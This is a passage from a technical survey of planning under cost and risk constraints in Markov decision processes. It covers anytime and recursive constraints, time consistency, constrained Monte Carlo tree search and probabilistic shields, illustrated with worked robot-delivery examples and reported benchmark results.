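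McMahan and Zhu's approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of η/H, so many totals coincide and the recorded total is at most η below the true one. As with McMahan's 2025 algorithm, the policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed the budget by up to η. With one limit and positive costs, the running time grows as H³S²A(c_max/η)², where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. Each additional limit multiplies the running time by (H c_max/η)².

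If even a small excess is unacceptable, the planner can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − η. The true total then stays within B, but the guarantee on return refers to the best policy for the smaller budget. For the parcels with η = 10, that guarantee drops from 220 to 180. With only one limit, McMahan's method avoids this problem by rounding returns instead of costs.

McMahan and Zhu tested their algorithms on random knapsack problems. The exact method took about a minute with 15 steps. The approximation with a relative tolerance of 10% handled 100 steps in 2 seconds, but total costs in those runs could never exceed the budget, so those runs tested only speed. In separate tests with tighter budgets and up to 50 steps, the strictly feasible version earned nearly as much as the one that may overspend, even in the worst of ten trials. The sudden losses that the theory allows did not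 appear, but these problems have only a single state, which makes them a mild test.

### Choosing between them

| Method | What is proved | Return given up | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected limit | Average within the limit | None | Polynomial; under a second for 1,000 customers |
| Hoeffding margin | Each limit fails with probability at most α, for independent agents | Large for small teams, small for very large ones | About the same |
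| Adaptive relaxation | No strict bound | Little in the experiments with many agents | Repeated planning and simulation |
| Running total in the state | Limit fails with probability at most α | None beyond what α requires | Polynomial in a model that can be exponentially larger |
| Allocation in advance | Limit holds in every run | All but 1/n in the lottery | NP-hard; a few dozen agents |
| Anytime constraint, exact | Limit holds at every step of every run | None beyond what the hard limit requires | Exponential in the worst case |
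| Anytime constraint, rounded | Excess of at most η at any step | None | Polynomial if costs are bounded and limits few |

Tracking the running total seems the best choice for one agent with coarse costs, because it gives the exact guarantee and keeps the problem a manageable size. For hundreds of independent agents that cannot communicate, Hoeffding's margin is the only method in the table that both scales and bounds the probability of a violation.

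A limit on expected cost is often good enough. The survey by de Nijs and colleagues mentions power lines, which heat up when overloaded but suffer no harm if the load soon returns to normal. In maintenance, the chance of finding several major defects at once may be so small that planning for the worst case would waste most of the budget, and it is better to revise the plan if that case arises.

A limit on expected cost is easier to justify when there are many runs. Suppose an advertiser runs independent campaigns with equal budgets, and each campaign costs at most twice its budget and stays within budget on average. Over 10,000 campaigns, the chance of overspending by more than 5% in total is less than 4 in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality. Over 100 campaigns, the inequality only shows that the chance is at most 88%, so a useful guarantee here requires thousands of runs or costs that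 vary less. The argument also fails if one bad run prevents later ones, for example if overspending bankrupts the advertiser.

Even for safety, an expected limit has the advantage over a chance constraint that it also counts crashes after the first. If the robot with 100 deliveries has already crashed once in a run, any further crashes still count against the limit. A planner with the flag in its state can impose both limits at once, since both are linear in the occupancies of the enlarged model.

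## Does the guarantee still hold partway through a run?

A CMDP limits the expected cost calculated at the start of the run. Partway through, the expected remaining cost, given what has happened so far, can be well above that limit, even under a feasible, optimal policy.

Suppose the delivery robot is sent at random to depot A or depot B, with equal probability, and makes one delivery from there. As before, the safe route earns 4 and the fast route crashes with probability 0.2. The fast route still earns 10 from A, but only 6 from B. The limit is still 0.1 expected crashes per run.

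The best plan takes risks where they add the most return, so it goes fast from A and safely from B. Its expected return is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and its expected number of crashes is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly the limit. But once the robot reaches A, its expected number of crashes is 0.2, twice the limit.

The owner could require at most 0.1 expected crashes at each depot. The robot would then toss a fair coin at both, earning an average of 7 from A and 5 from B, or 6 overall. A robot that replans on arrival using the original limit does the same. Half of the risk moves from A to B, but expected crashes per run are still 0.1, so the owner gives up 1 unit of return without reducing the average number of crashes.

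### Why the rest of an optimal plan may not be optimal

Dynamic programming works backwards and solves each later state once. This relies on Bellman's principle that an optimal policy stays optimal from every later state, which fails for the two depots. With a limit of 0.1, the coin toss is the best plan for a robot that starts at A, and also for one that starts at B. The right choice at A depends on what the robot would have done at B, so a planner can't solve the depots separately.

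The limit can also make an agent more cautious than it would be after a fresh start. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). With probability 0.5, the agent lands in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between a region that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 per step but where it spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on time in bad states is 12.5%. An agent that started at this choice could take the $20. But when the limit applies from the true start, taking the $20 gives an average of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%. The agent therefore has to take the $10, because the average includes the first region even after the agent knows it has avoided it.

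Chong and colleagues preserve a form of Bellman's principle by letting the limit change during the run. They prove that, under standard optimality conditions, the rest of the plan is optimal for a residual limit, which accounts for the cost on the other branches. In Haviv's example the residual limit is 5%. For the robot it is 0.2 at A and 0 at B.

They also show that one price satisfies Bellman's equation at every state the plan reaches. Any price between 10 and 30 per crash makes fast the best choice at A and safe the best choice at B. At a price of 20, for example, the fast route is worth 6 from A and 2 from B, compared with 4 for the safe route. A robot that replans on arrival therefore keeps to the original plan if it carries the price along instead of the limit. (If two actions tie at that price, the robot still needs to know how to mix them.)

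Chong and colleagues point out that a residual limit can be very loose in states the agent rarely reaches. If the robot reached A in one run out of ten and always took the safe route from B, the residual limit at A would be 1, so even a route that always crashed would be allowed.

An ordinary limit still gives some protection partway through a run. Without discounting, the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost moves up or down as the agent learns more, but its average stays the same. If costs are never negative, the chance that this sum ever reaches K times the limit is therefore at most 1/K. In the robot example, the sum reaches twice the limit in half of the runs, which is as often as the bound allows.

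Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, make the changing limit part of the state. After each random event, the policy adjusts the limit, and the adjustments must average zero. At the end of the run, the limit must always be at least the actual cost. The robot's limit starts at 0.1 and becomes 0.2 at A or 0 at B. If the robot then goes fast from A, the limit becomes 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, which averages to the 0.2 it had at A.

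This turns a limit in expectation into a hard limit at the end of the run, which dynamic programming can handle. The resulting policy is time-consistent: a planner who restarts at A with the current limit of 0.2 makes the same decision. The proof assumes that the random events are independent and have finitely many outcomes. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a comparable "risk-to-go" for limits on risk measures and uses it to solve Haviv's example.

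Time consistency makes replanning harmless, but the robot at A still faces 0.2 expected crashes. An owner who finds that unacceptable has to add constraints.

### Checking the limit after every history

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) adds such constraints to problems where the agent can't see the state directly. The agent instead works from a belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates after each observation.

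Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Driving over rocks causes wheel damage of 10, and expected damage may not exceed 5. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and a sensor reading raises that probability to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.2. In a simplified version, the optimal plan is to approach tunnel A and drive through it whatever the sensor shows, for a return of 12 and expected damage of 5. Committing to B from the start also causes damage of 5 but returns only 10. In half of its runs, the rover gets the 0.8 reading and drives into tunnel A with expected damage of 8, even though it could still choose a less damaging option. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. Banning randomised policies would not prevent it, because this policy is already deterministic.

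Replanning with the current belief and remaining budget can make the outcome worse. In simulations, a rover that approached tunnel A and then changed its plan when the sensor showed rocks earned an average of only 6.12. It would have earned 10 by choosing tunnel B at the outset.

A recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP) requires that, for every history h the policy can reach,

W(h) + γᵗ C(π | h) ≤ d.

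W(h) is the discounted expected cost of the actions already taken, each judged by the agent's belief at the time, and C(π | h) is the expected cost from now on. Equivalently, the expected remaining cost must always fit a budget D, which starts at d and changes after each action to

Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − expected cost of the action) / γ.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal. As under a hard limit, randomising does not improve the return, because the limit applies again once the history includes the chosen action. Every action that the policy might draw must therefore be admissible on its own. Ho and colleagues also prove that Bellman's principle holds when the state consists of the belief and the remaining budget. Repeated dynamic programming updates then converge to the optimal return, provided that the initial values correctly identify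 the situations from which no admissible policy exists.

These constraints are stricter than they look, because costs are never negative and so W(h) itself can never exceed d. If the agent can see the state, W(h) is the cost accumulated so far, and the recursive constraint becomes a hard limit on the total, much like the anytime constraints of McMahan and Zhu. The constraint averages only over uncertainty about the hidden state.

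With two depots, the robot can't choose its route by coin toss, because if the coin came up "fast", the expected cost would be 0.2, which exceeds the limit. The robot must therefore take the safe route from both depots, and it earns 4. This calculation treats a crash as a cost of 0.2 for choosing the fast route. If the model instead assigns a cost of 1 on entering an observed "crashed" state, any route that could lead to a crash is inadmissible, however unlikely the crash.

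### An algorithm for recursive constraints

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, handles a single cost and works as follows.

1. Compute a policy that comes close to minimising expected cost, to serve as a fallback at the edge of the search.
2. Grow a tree of possible histories. Half of the sampling passes follow the most promising actions, and half are random.
3. At each node, store the belief, the remaining budget, upper and lower bounds on return and cost, and a number of steps for which the constraints are certain to hold. Update these from the node's children, using only actions whose cost fits the budget.
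4. Delete nodes where even the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget, and actions that are provably worse than another admissible action.
5. Stop when the policy is certain to meet the constraints forever and the bounds on its return at the root differ by at most ε.

The upper bound on return is initially computed without the cost limit, while the lower bound comes from the fallback policy. To certify that policy at the edge of the tree, ARCS uses the highest cost c that it can incur in one step. Its total discounted cost is then at most c/(1 − γ), so a remaining budget of that size is enough however long the policy runs. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the required budget is 2. With a budget of 1, ARCS can certify the policy for only six steps, although it may be safe for much longer.

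If ARCS stops, its policy meets every recursive constraint and is within ε of the best policy that does. But it may never stop, because the certification test is conservative and some problems need an infinitely deep search. If it runs out of time, it can return its best policy so far, along with the number of steps certified. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) suggests that its method, a tree search that plans as the agent acts, could also be used for RC-POMDPs.

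Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, a column-generation method that limits expected cost only as measured from the start of a run. They tested CGCP both with a single plan and with replanning before every action. Each planner had 300 seconds, and the replanning version could use up to that long for every action. The table shows the average return and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero.

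| Problem | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 201 states | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 3,201 states | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 12,545 states | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
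| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The violation rates measure how often a policy that is feasible from the start breaks the stricter rule. They don't mean that CGCP failed at its own task, since its average costs were within the limits or close enough that sampling error could explain the difference. In the tunnels problem, CGCP drove through the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there.

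The differences in return are harder to interpret because they reflect both the constraints and the quality of the search. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it no longer mattered, ARCS matched a standard POMDP solver on the rock problem with 201 states, so its lower return on that problem probably comes from the constraints. On the problem with 3,201 states, ARCS reached only 14.9 after 300 seconds, while the standard solver reached 23.9. In a problem with 247,809 states, both ARCS and CGCP went straight to the exit without touching a rock.

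### A fresh limit at every state

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the cost constraint to hold from every point in a run. Each state s has a limit θ(s), and the expected discounted cost from that state onward may not exceed it, whatever history led there. Their motivating example is a robot that enters a crowded area, where the risk to people nearby can be high even if the average risk from the robot's original starting point is low.

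Unlike the recursive constraint, this one ignores past costs, so a robot that has already crashed gets the same allowance as one that hasn't. It also applies in each state before the agent draws an action, so the agent may randomise. If all the limits are 0.1, the robot with two depots can toss its coin and earn 6.

Stationary policies can be suboptimal here, although they suffice for ordinary discounted CMDPs. Suppose a robot starts at either a school or a warehouse with equal probability, and both routes lead to the same crossing. At the crossing, a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0 at the school and 1 elsewhere. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities at the crossing wherever the robot started, so it must always choose the safe action, and its return is 0. A policy that depends on the starting state can choose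 the risky action after the warehouse, for an expected return of γ/2.

Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is also NP-hard, even if the policy may exceed each limit by a small fixed amount. Gan and Mandal prove this using logical formulas with clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each run picks a random clause. The agent chooses one of its three terms and moves to the state for that variable, where one action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. If the term was "x", the agent has already earned γ and used up its limit, so it must take the zero-cost action, but if the term was "not x", it earns a reward only by taking the action with cost 1.

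A stationary policy must act the same way in the state for variable x whichever clause led there, so it effectively sets each variable to true or false. Computing the best return for such a policy would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable or far from satisfiable, which is NP-hard. A policy with memory avoids this difficulty because it can treat x as true after one clause and false after another.

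### Value-set iteration

History-dependent policies can be exponentially large when written out, but Gan and Mandal show how to compute a nearly optimal one in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For each state s, their method computes the set of (return, cost) pairs that some feasible policy can achieve from there. A pair is in the set if its cost is within the limit θ(s) and it can be produced by a mix of actions followed by achievable pairs in the next states.

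Without discounting, the set at depot A is the line segment from (4, 0) to (7, 0.1), and the set at depot B is the segment from (4, 0) to (5, 0.1). The best pair at the start is (6, 0.1), the average of the two upper endpoints.

The achievable sets depend on one another, so the method finds them by iteration. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size, so every state's set starts as a square containing all pairs of totals up to that size. Each round recomputes the sets from the previous ones. The sets can only shrink, and they never lose an achievable pair. Gan and Mandal prove that the sets converge to exactly the achievable ones. Starting from sets that contain every achievable pair matters because the equations can have other solutions, such as empty sets at every state.

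The exact sets are polygons whose number of edges can grow exponentially from round to round. The practical version places a grid over the square, with spacing

ξ = (1 − γ) · min(ε, η/2),

and replaces each polygon with the convex hull of all grid points within ξ of it. The new polygon contains the old one and extends at most ξ beyond it. Every round that changes anything removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so the procedure has to stop. If the set for the starting state ends up empty, no policy meets all the limits exactly.

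To act, the agent doesn't need to store a full policy or its whole history, only a target pair of return and cost.

1. Begin with the pair that has the highest return in the starting state's set.
2. Solve a linear program for the action probabilities and for a new target in each possible next state. The new targets must lie in those states' sets, and the total they imply must match the current target to within ξ.
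3. Draw an action, observe the next state, adopt its target and repeat.

The robot starts with the target (6, 0.1) and changes it to (7, 0.1) at A or (5, 0.1) at B. Like Carpentier and colleagues' moving limit, this update divides the future cost among the possible outcomes, but here no outcome may receive more than its state allows.

Small mismatches don't build up over a long run, because discounting shrinks the later ones. Let e be the largest difference between a target and the true expected totals after any history. One step adds at most ξ, and errors from the next step onward count only γ times as much, so

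e ≤ ξ + γe, and therefore e ≤ ξ/(1 − γ).

With the chosen spacing, e is at most ε and at most η/2. The first target's return is at least that of the best feasible policy, because no achievable pair is ever dropped from the sets. The policy's return is therefore at most ε below the optimum. A target's cost can exceed θ(s) by up to ξ, which is also at most η/2. The two errors add up to at most η, so the expected remaining cost never exceeds a state's limit by more than η, whatever has happened earlier in the run.

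The running time is polynomial, but the bound is large. With γ = 0.9 and ε = η = 0.1, the spacing is 0.005 and each state has about 16 million grid points. The basic version solves a linear program for each point in every round. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of costs.

Gan and Mandal's Python implementation starts from a small polygon and uses mixed-integer programs to look for grid points beyond each edge until none are left, which avoids checking every point. The sets for different states can be computed in parallel. On a problem with 4 states and 5 actions, the sets stopped changing after 37 rounds. This shows that the method can run in practice, but is little evidence of how it would perform with a thousand states.

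### When a limit on the whole run is the right one

For the owner of a large fleet, the original plan for the two depots may be better, because it earns 7 instead of 6 with the same expected number of crashes. Similarly, in the simplified cave, the plan that Ho and colleagues call self-destructive earns 2 more than committing to tunnel B, with the same average damage. If damage matters only for the total repair bill across hundreds of rovers, it seems odd to give up return to avoid damage in one particular tunnel.

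Chong and colleagues also find it reasonable for the limit to change as the agent uses up its allowance. An advertiser that spends little in its first month would expect to spend the savings in the second. Recursive constraints permit this because any unspent budget carries over, but limits at every state do not, because the allowance depends only on the current state. Gan and Mandal give online services as another motivation. These services often have an error budget for a whole period, and a team that has had few outages could reasonably argue that it may take more risks later.

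The robot at A has a weaker claim to extra risk, since it hasn't saved any. It may take double the risk only because it would have been careful at B. Whether that is fair depends on who bears the risk. An insurer that covers both depots has no reason to object, but people who live near A face twice the risk that the limit seemed to allow and don't benefit from the lower risk at B.

Haviv's example needs a different fix. The agent can't avoid the bad states in the region that pays nothing, so counting them only restricts its choices elsewhere. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent can control. If the 12.5% limit applied only after it had left that region, the agent could take the $20.

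Setting a limit at every state also lets the owner make deliberate exceptions. If the owner sets the limit to 0.2 at depot A and leaves it at 0.1 at the start and at B, the robot can follow the original plan and earn 7. The higher risk at A is then stated as a number, which the people living there can see and dispute.

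## What can be guaranteed when the agent plans as it acts?

An agent can choose one action, see what happens and plan again from there, without considering most of the situations that a complete policy has to cover. But this leaves no written policy to check, so a guarantee has to cover the whole procedure, including every search the agent might run and the budget it carries from one search to the next.

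### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. The root is the current situation, and each branch is an action followed by one of its outcomes. The search repeats four steps until time runs out.

1. Selection: starting at the root, move down the tree, choosing actions that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
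2. Expansion: on reaching the edge of the tree, add a new node.
3. Rollout: simulate the rest of the run from the new node with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the averages stored at every node on the path back to the root.

The agent then takes the action that looks best at the root, observes the outcome and starts again from there. For the selection step, most versions use a rule called UCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

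average return so far + C √(log N / Nₐ),

where N counts the visits to the node, Nₐ counts the times the search has tried action a there, and C is a constant. The second term grows for neglected actions, so the search returns to them eventually.

Unlike the linear program, which uses exact transition probabilities, MCTS relies on averages over its simulations. If it simulates the fast route ten times, there is an 11% chance that none of the simulations crashes and it estimates the risk as zero. Rarer crashes take more simulations to detect. If an action has a crash probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 simulations of it include no crash. The averages also include exploratory actions and random rollouts, so even a large sample doesn't directly measure the policy that the agent will follow.

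### The budget that the agent carries forward

Even a search with perfect estimates can exceed the limit if the agent miscalculates how much of it remains. Suppose again that the robot has two deliveries and a total limit of 0.1, and that the fast route earns 10 on the first delivery but only 5 on the second. The robot's best plan is to choose the route for the first delivery by tossing a fair coin and to take the safe route on the second, for a return of 11.

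Suppose the coin toss selects the safe route. The robot has had no risk of a crash so far, so it may seem to have its full 0.1 left. If it spends that on the second delivery by tossing the coin again, its expected cost over the whole run is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

It earns 11.25, more than any feasible policy. This is a mistake because the robot had already used up the budget when it agreed to toss the coin. The fast result fit within the budget only because the coin could also give the safe result.

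Kurečka and colleagues state two conditions that rule out such errors. Let b be the current budget, c the immediate cost and b′ the budget after the update. Then

- b ≥ E[c + γb′], where the average covers both the random choice of action and its random outcome, and
- b′ must be at least the lowest expected cost that is achievable from the new situation, provided that b was achievable to begin with.

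If the probabilities are exact, these conditions are enough to keep the agent's expected cost within its original limit. If the agent keeps to b′ from the next step onward, its expected cost from now on is at most E[c + γb′], which is at most b. Repeating this argument backwards from the end of the run, where no further cost can arise, extends the guarantee to the first step. The second condition is needed because the agent can't keep to a budget that no policy achieves.

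For the robot, a sound update sets the remaining budget to 0 after either result of the coin toss. Subtracting the expected cost of the chosen route would instead leave 0.1 after the safe route and −0.1 after the fast one. These budgets satisfy the averaging condition, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.1. But no policy has a negative number of crashes, so the robot can't meet the budget of −0.1 after going fast, though it can still use the remaining 0.1 after going safe.

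The moving limit of Carpentier and colleagues follows the same averaging principle. In tree search, the agent has to apply this principle to estimates.

### A single price for the whole tree

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP because earlier methods for constrained problems with hidden states needed an explicit model and hardly scaled to large problems. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* describes how CC-POMCP keeps separate estimates of return and cost at each node and picks actions by return minus λ times cost, plus an exploration bonus, where λ is the weight on cost. Between simulations, CC-POMCP raises λ if the estimated cost at the root is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

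The dual function is convex in the Lagrange multiplier λ, so a planner that solved the λ-penalized problem exactly at each step could find the best λ by repeatedly adjusting it. CC-POMCP adjusts λ using noisy estimates from an unfinished search, so its penalized return is not a valid dual bound.

Kurečka and colleagues also argue that CC-POMCP's budget update is unsound, and give a counterexample. An agent with a cost limit of 0.5 has one available action, which leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one of them, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. This contributes 0.5 to the expected cost, which is the entire limit, so the agent must incur no cost in the other state. According to their analysis, CC-POMCP adjusts the budget for the chosen action and its expected immediate cost but not for the state that follows. The agent therefore has a budget of 0.5 in either state, and its expected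 cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. More simulations would not correct this, because the error is in the budget update.

Their other objection is that a search using a single value of λ at a time explores a narrow range of policies. Until λ settles, most simulations follow policies that are either too risky or too cautious.

### A linear program over the sampled tree

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) proves a stronger result for a different kind of limit, a chance constraint. Its algorithm, RAMCP, maximises expected return while keeping the probability that a run's return falls below a threshold τ to at most α.

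RAMCP first runs an ordinary tree search that ignores the constraint. Whenever a simulated run reaches τ, the algorithm copies its history into a second tree and computes the exact probability of each branch. It uses this tree to maintain an upper bound U on the lowest achievable risk. U starts at 1 because no successful run has been found. For each action, RAMCP adds up the probability of the outcomes from which it has found a way to succeed, and counts everything else as failure. If it has found sure ways to succeed after outcomes with a total probability of 0.8, the risk is at most 0.2, whatever the unexplored outcomes contain. A linear program over the second tree then chooses the action probabilities and sets how much risk the agent may take after each observation.

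Chatterjee and colleagues contrast this with RAO*, an earlier algorithm that estimates the risk of unexplored states optimistically. In their example, the permitted risk is 2/3. If RAO* is stopped early, it can choose an action with an estimated risk of 1/4, although every deterministic policy that takes this action has a risk of at least 3/4.

RAMCP has two proven guarantees. With unlimited search time and a suitable exploration constant, its risk converges to at most α and its return converges to the best that any feasible policy achieves. The second, more useful guarantee holds no matter when the search stops. If the upper bound is u after the search for the first action, the probability that the run falls short of τ is at most the larger of u and α. When u exceeds α, the algorithm can report that it cannot guarantee meeting the limit, and it switches to minimising risk.

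This guarantee needs a finite horizon, rewards that the agent can observe, and exact transition and observation probabilities. Exact probabilities are slow to compute, and Chatterjee and colleagues name them as the main obstacle on larger problems. There is no corresponding bound on the return after a finite search.

In tests on a maze with 67,584 states, RAMCP had five seconds for its first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one. With a permitted risk of 0.41, its average return was 1,167, compared with 645 for a version restricted to deterministic policies.

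Kurečka and colleagues also criticise RAMCP, and one of them, Petr Novotný, co-wrote the RAMCP paper. They object that its search ignores cost, so the tree may contain few safe and valuable options for the linear program to combine. They also found that its updates sometimes broke the averaging condition, and the budget then grew until the constraint had no effect. They tested it with a limit on expected cost, a case that the bound of Chatterjee and colleagues does not cover.

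### A trained safety critic

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) moves cost estimation out of the search. Before deployment, it uses an accurate but slow simulator to train a safety critic, a group of neural networks that predict the expected future cost of an action. The training runs use several weights on cost so that they include many states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. During deployment, the agent searches with a faster, less accurate simulator. At each new node, the search adds the cost along the path to the critic's prediction for each action and removes the actions whose total exceeds the limit.

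This test is stricter than a limit on expected cost requires. For a single delivery, a perfect critic would predict 0.2 crashes for the fast route, so the test would remove it. The robot would earn 4 instead of the 7 it could earn by choosing between routes at random, because the test examines each action separately. However, the published pseudocode counts cost only from the current state onward, so if the limit applies to the whole run, the agent needs a sound budget update between actions.

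C-MCTS relies on testing for its safety. Parthasarathy and colleagues retrain the critic until the resulting agent meets the limit in the accurate simulator. On Rocksample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, their agent earned more reward than CC-POMCP over 100 episodes per configuration. Its average cost stayed just below the limit, and it exceeded the limit in fewer episodes than CC-POMCP did.

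The agent's safety is sensitive to how much disagreement between the networks the search tolerates. When they disagree by more than a chosen amount, the search disregards the critic and keeps the action. Parthasarathy and colleagues tried a tolerance of 0.5 and a stricter one of 0.1. The stricter setting made the agent less safe and pushed its average cost over the limit, because the search ignored most of the critic's warnings. Removing an action when the networks disagree seems more natural for a safety-critical task, though it might leave the agent with few actions. The agent was also less safe when the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5% than when the error was up to 11.7%.

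### A trade-off curve at every node

Threshold UCT, the algorithm of Kurečka and colleagues, stores a curve at each node instead of using a single penalty per unit of cost. The curve gives the best estimated return for every expected cost. On the second delivery, the robot's curve runs from (0, 4) for the safe route to (0.2, 5) for the fast one. The algorithm computes the curve at the start by adding the cost and return of each first action to the curve that follows it and keeping the best combinations. The corners of this starting curve are (0, 8) for safe twice, (0.2, 14) for fast then safe, and (0.4, 15) for fast twice.

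The limit of 0.1 lies halfway between the corners at 0 and 0.2, so the robot chooses between their first actions with equal probability. Its budget then becomes the cost of the chosen action's corner, which is 0 for the safe route and 0.2 for the fast route. The expected crashes on the fast route use up the 0.2, so either way the robot has 0 left for the second delivery. If an action has several outcomes, the algorithm divides the budget among them according to their curves, as Gan and Mandal's method does with its targets. The search uses the same rules, with an exploration bonus added to the curves, so it concentrates on branches that suit the remaining budget.

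Kurečka and colleagues prove that if a feasible policy exists, then for any η > 0 there is some number of simulations per action that brings the expected cost to at most the limit plus η. The theorem does not give a guarantee on the return or the number of simulations needed.

That number could be enormous. The proof requires the search to visit every possible history until the estimated probabilities are accurate, and it relies on each action being tried on the order of log N times in N visits to a node. Ignoring constants, trying a rarely chosen action ten times takes about 22,000 visits to its parent node. If the search reaches that parent only through another rarely chosen action, those 22,000 visits take about e^22,000 visits one level higher. The experiments ran for 100 or 200 steps, with roughly a thousand simulations or fewer per decision, so the theorem is no evidence that those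 searches were long enough.

The experiments used three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a maze where a trap can destroy it, which incurs a cost of 1. In SoftAvoid, each visit to a trap adds a small fixed cost and the robot continues. In Manhattan, a vehicle accepts maintenance jobs around the city and incurs a cost of 0.1 for each late arrival. The small mazes have about a thousand states, the large ones about 10¹⁷, and Manhattan about 10²¹.

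Kurečka and colleagues ran each algorithm 300 times on each of about 4,000 configurations, which varied the map, the limit and other settings. For the longest time allowance, the table shows the share of configurations whose average cost exceeded the limit. The figure in brackets is the share for which a statistical test could not confirm that the expected cost was at most 0.05 above the limit.

| Task | CC-POMCP | RAMCP | Threshold UCT |
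|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 41% (36%) | 31% (21%) | 22% (13%) |
| Avoid, large | 23% (6%) | 60% (41%) | 24% (6%) |
| SoftAvoid, small | 8% (3%) | 30% (10%) | 4% (1%) |
| SoftAvoid, large | 9% (0%) | 48% (33%) | 19% (0%) |
| Manhattan | 6% (0%) | 75% (55%) | 25% (0%) |

The figures outside the brackets penalize an algorithm that uses its whole budget, because a policy with an expected cost exactly at the limit will have a sample average above it about half the time. Threshold UCT tries to use the full limit, which may be why its violation rate on the large SoftAvoid mazes rose from 14% to 19% as it got more time. The test in brackets is fairer, but its tolerance of 0.05 is generous when some of the limits are only 0.15.

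CC-POMCP broke the limit less often than Threshold UCT on Manhattan because it refused almost all the jobs, and its return was up to ten times lower. Its return was also lower in the small mazes. Kurečka and colleagues compare returns only on configurations where both algorithms passed the statistical test. In those comparisons, Threshold UCT's return was about the same as RAMCP's or higher, with a clear advantage only on the large SoftAvoid mazes. Updating the curves takes time, so in the large mazes Threshold UCT ran about 1,000 simulations per decision while CC-POMCP ran about 2,600.

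Of the three, Threshold UCT seems the best choice for a limit on expected cost. However, it was not confirmed to meet the limit in 13% of the small Avoid configurations, which had only about a thousand states and which a linear program could have solved.

### Shields

A shield restricts the agent's choices at run time, using the risk of each state, computed in advance. If the restriction is correct, every policy that respects it is safe, however badly the agent plans.

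Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct a shield for a chance constraint that caps the agent's probability of reaching an unsafe state at α. They describe it as extending earlier shields that enforced hard constraints, and say that a previous probabilistic version could violate the limit in practice.

The construction begins with a number β(s) for each state, an upper bound on the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. For unsafe states β is 1. Elsewhere, at least one action must satisfy

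Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′) ≤ β(s), summed over s′,

which ensures that the agent always has a way to keep the risk within the bound. Ordinary value iteration approaches the lowest risk from below, and if it stops early it makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a sound variant that also provides an upper bound.

The shield then adds a safety level q to the state, meaning the highest risk the agent may still run. It starts at α. At each step the agent chooses action probabilities π(a) and a new level q′(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

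- q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, so no state gets a level that is impossible to keep, and
- Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q, summed over all actions and next states.

These are the two conditions for a sound budget update, applied to risk instead of cost.

Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and must finish at least 90% of runs without a crash. If it goes fast on the first delivery with probability 0.25, it crashes with probability 0.05. The crashed state has level 1, so this uses half of the 0.1 allowance. The remaining 0.05 is spread over the 95% of runs without a crash, so the level for the second delivery can be at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the robot may go fast with probability 0.26. The robot has to set that level before it randomly chooses a route for the first delivery, so it gets no extra allowance if it happens to choose the safe one.

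The safety proof shows by induction on n that, from a state with level q, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most q. For n = 0, this probability is 1 in an unsafe state, where q is also 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the bound holds for n steps, then the risk over n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step risks from the next states. This is at most the average of their levels, which is at most q by the second rule. The bound therefore holds for runs of any length, and the risk from the start is at most α.

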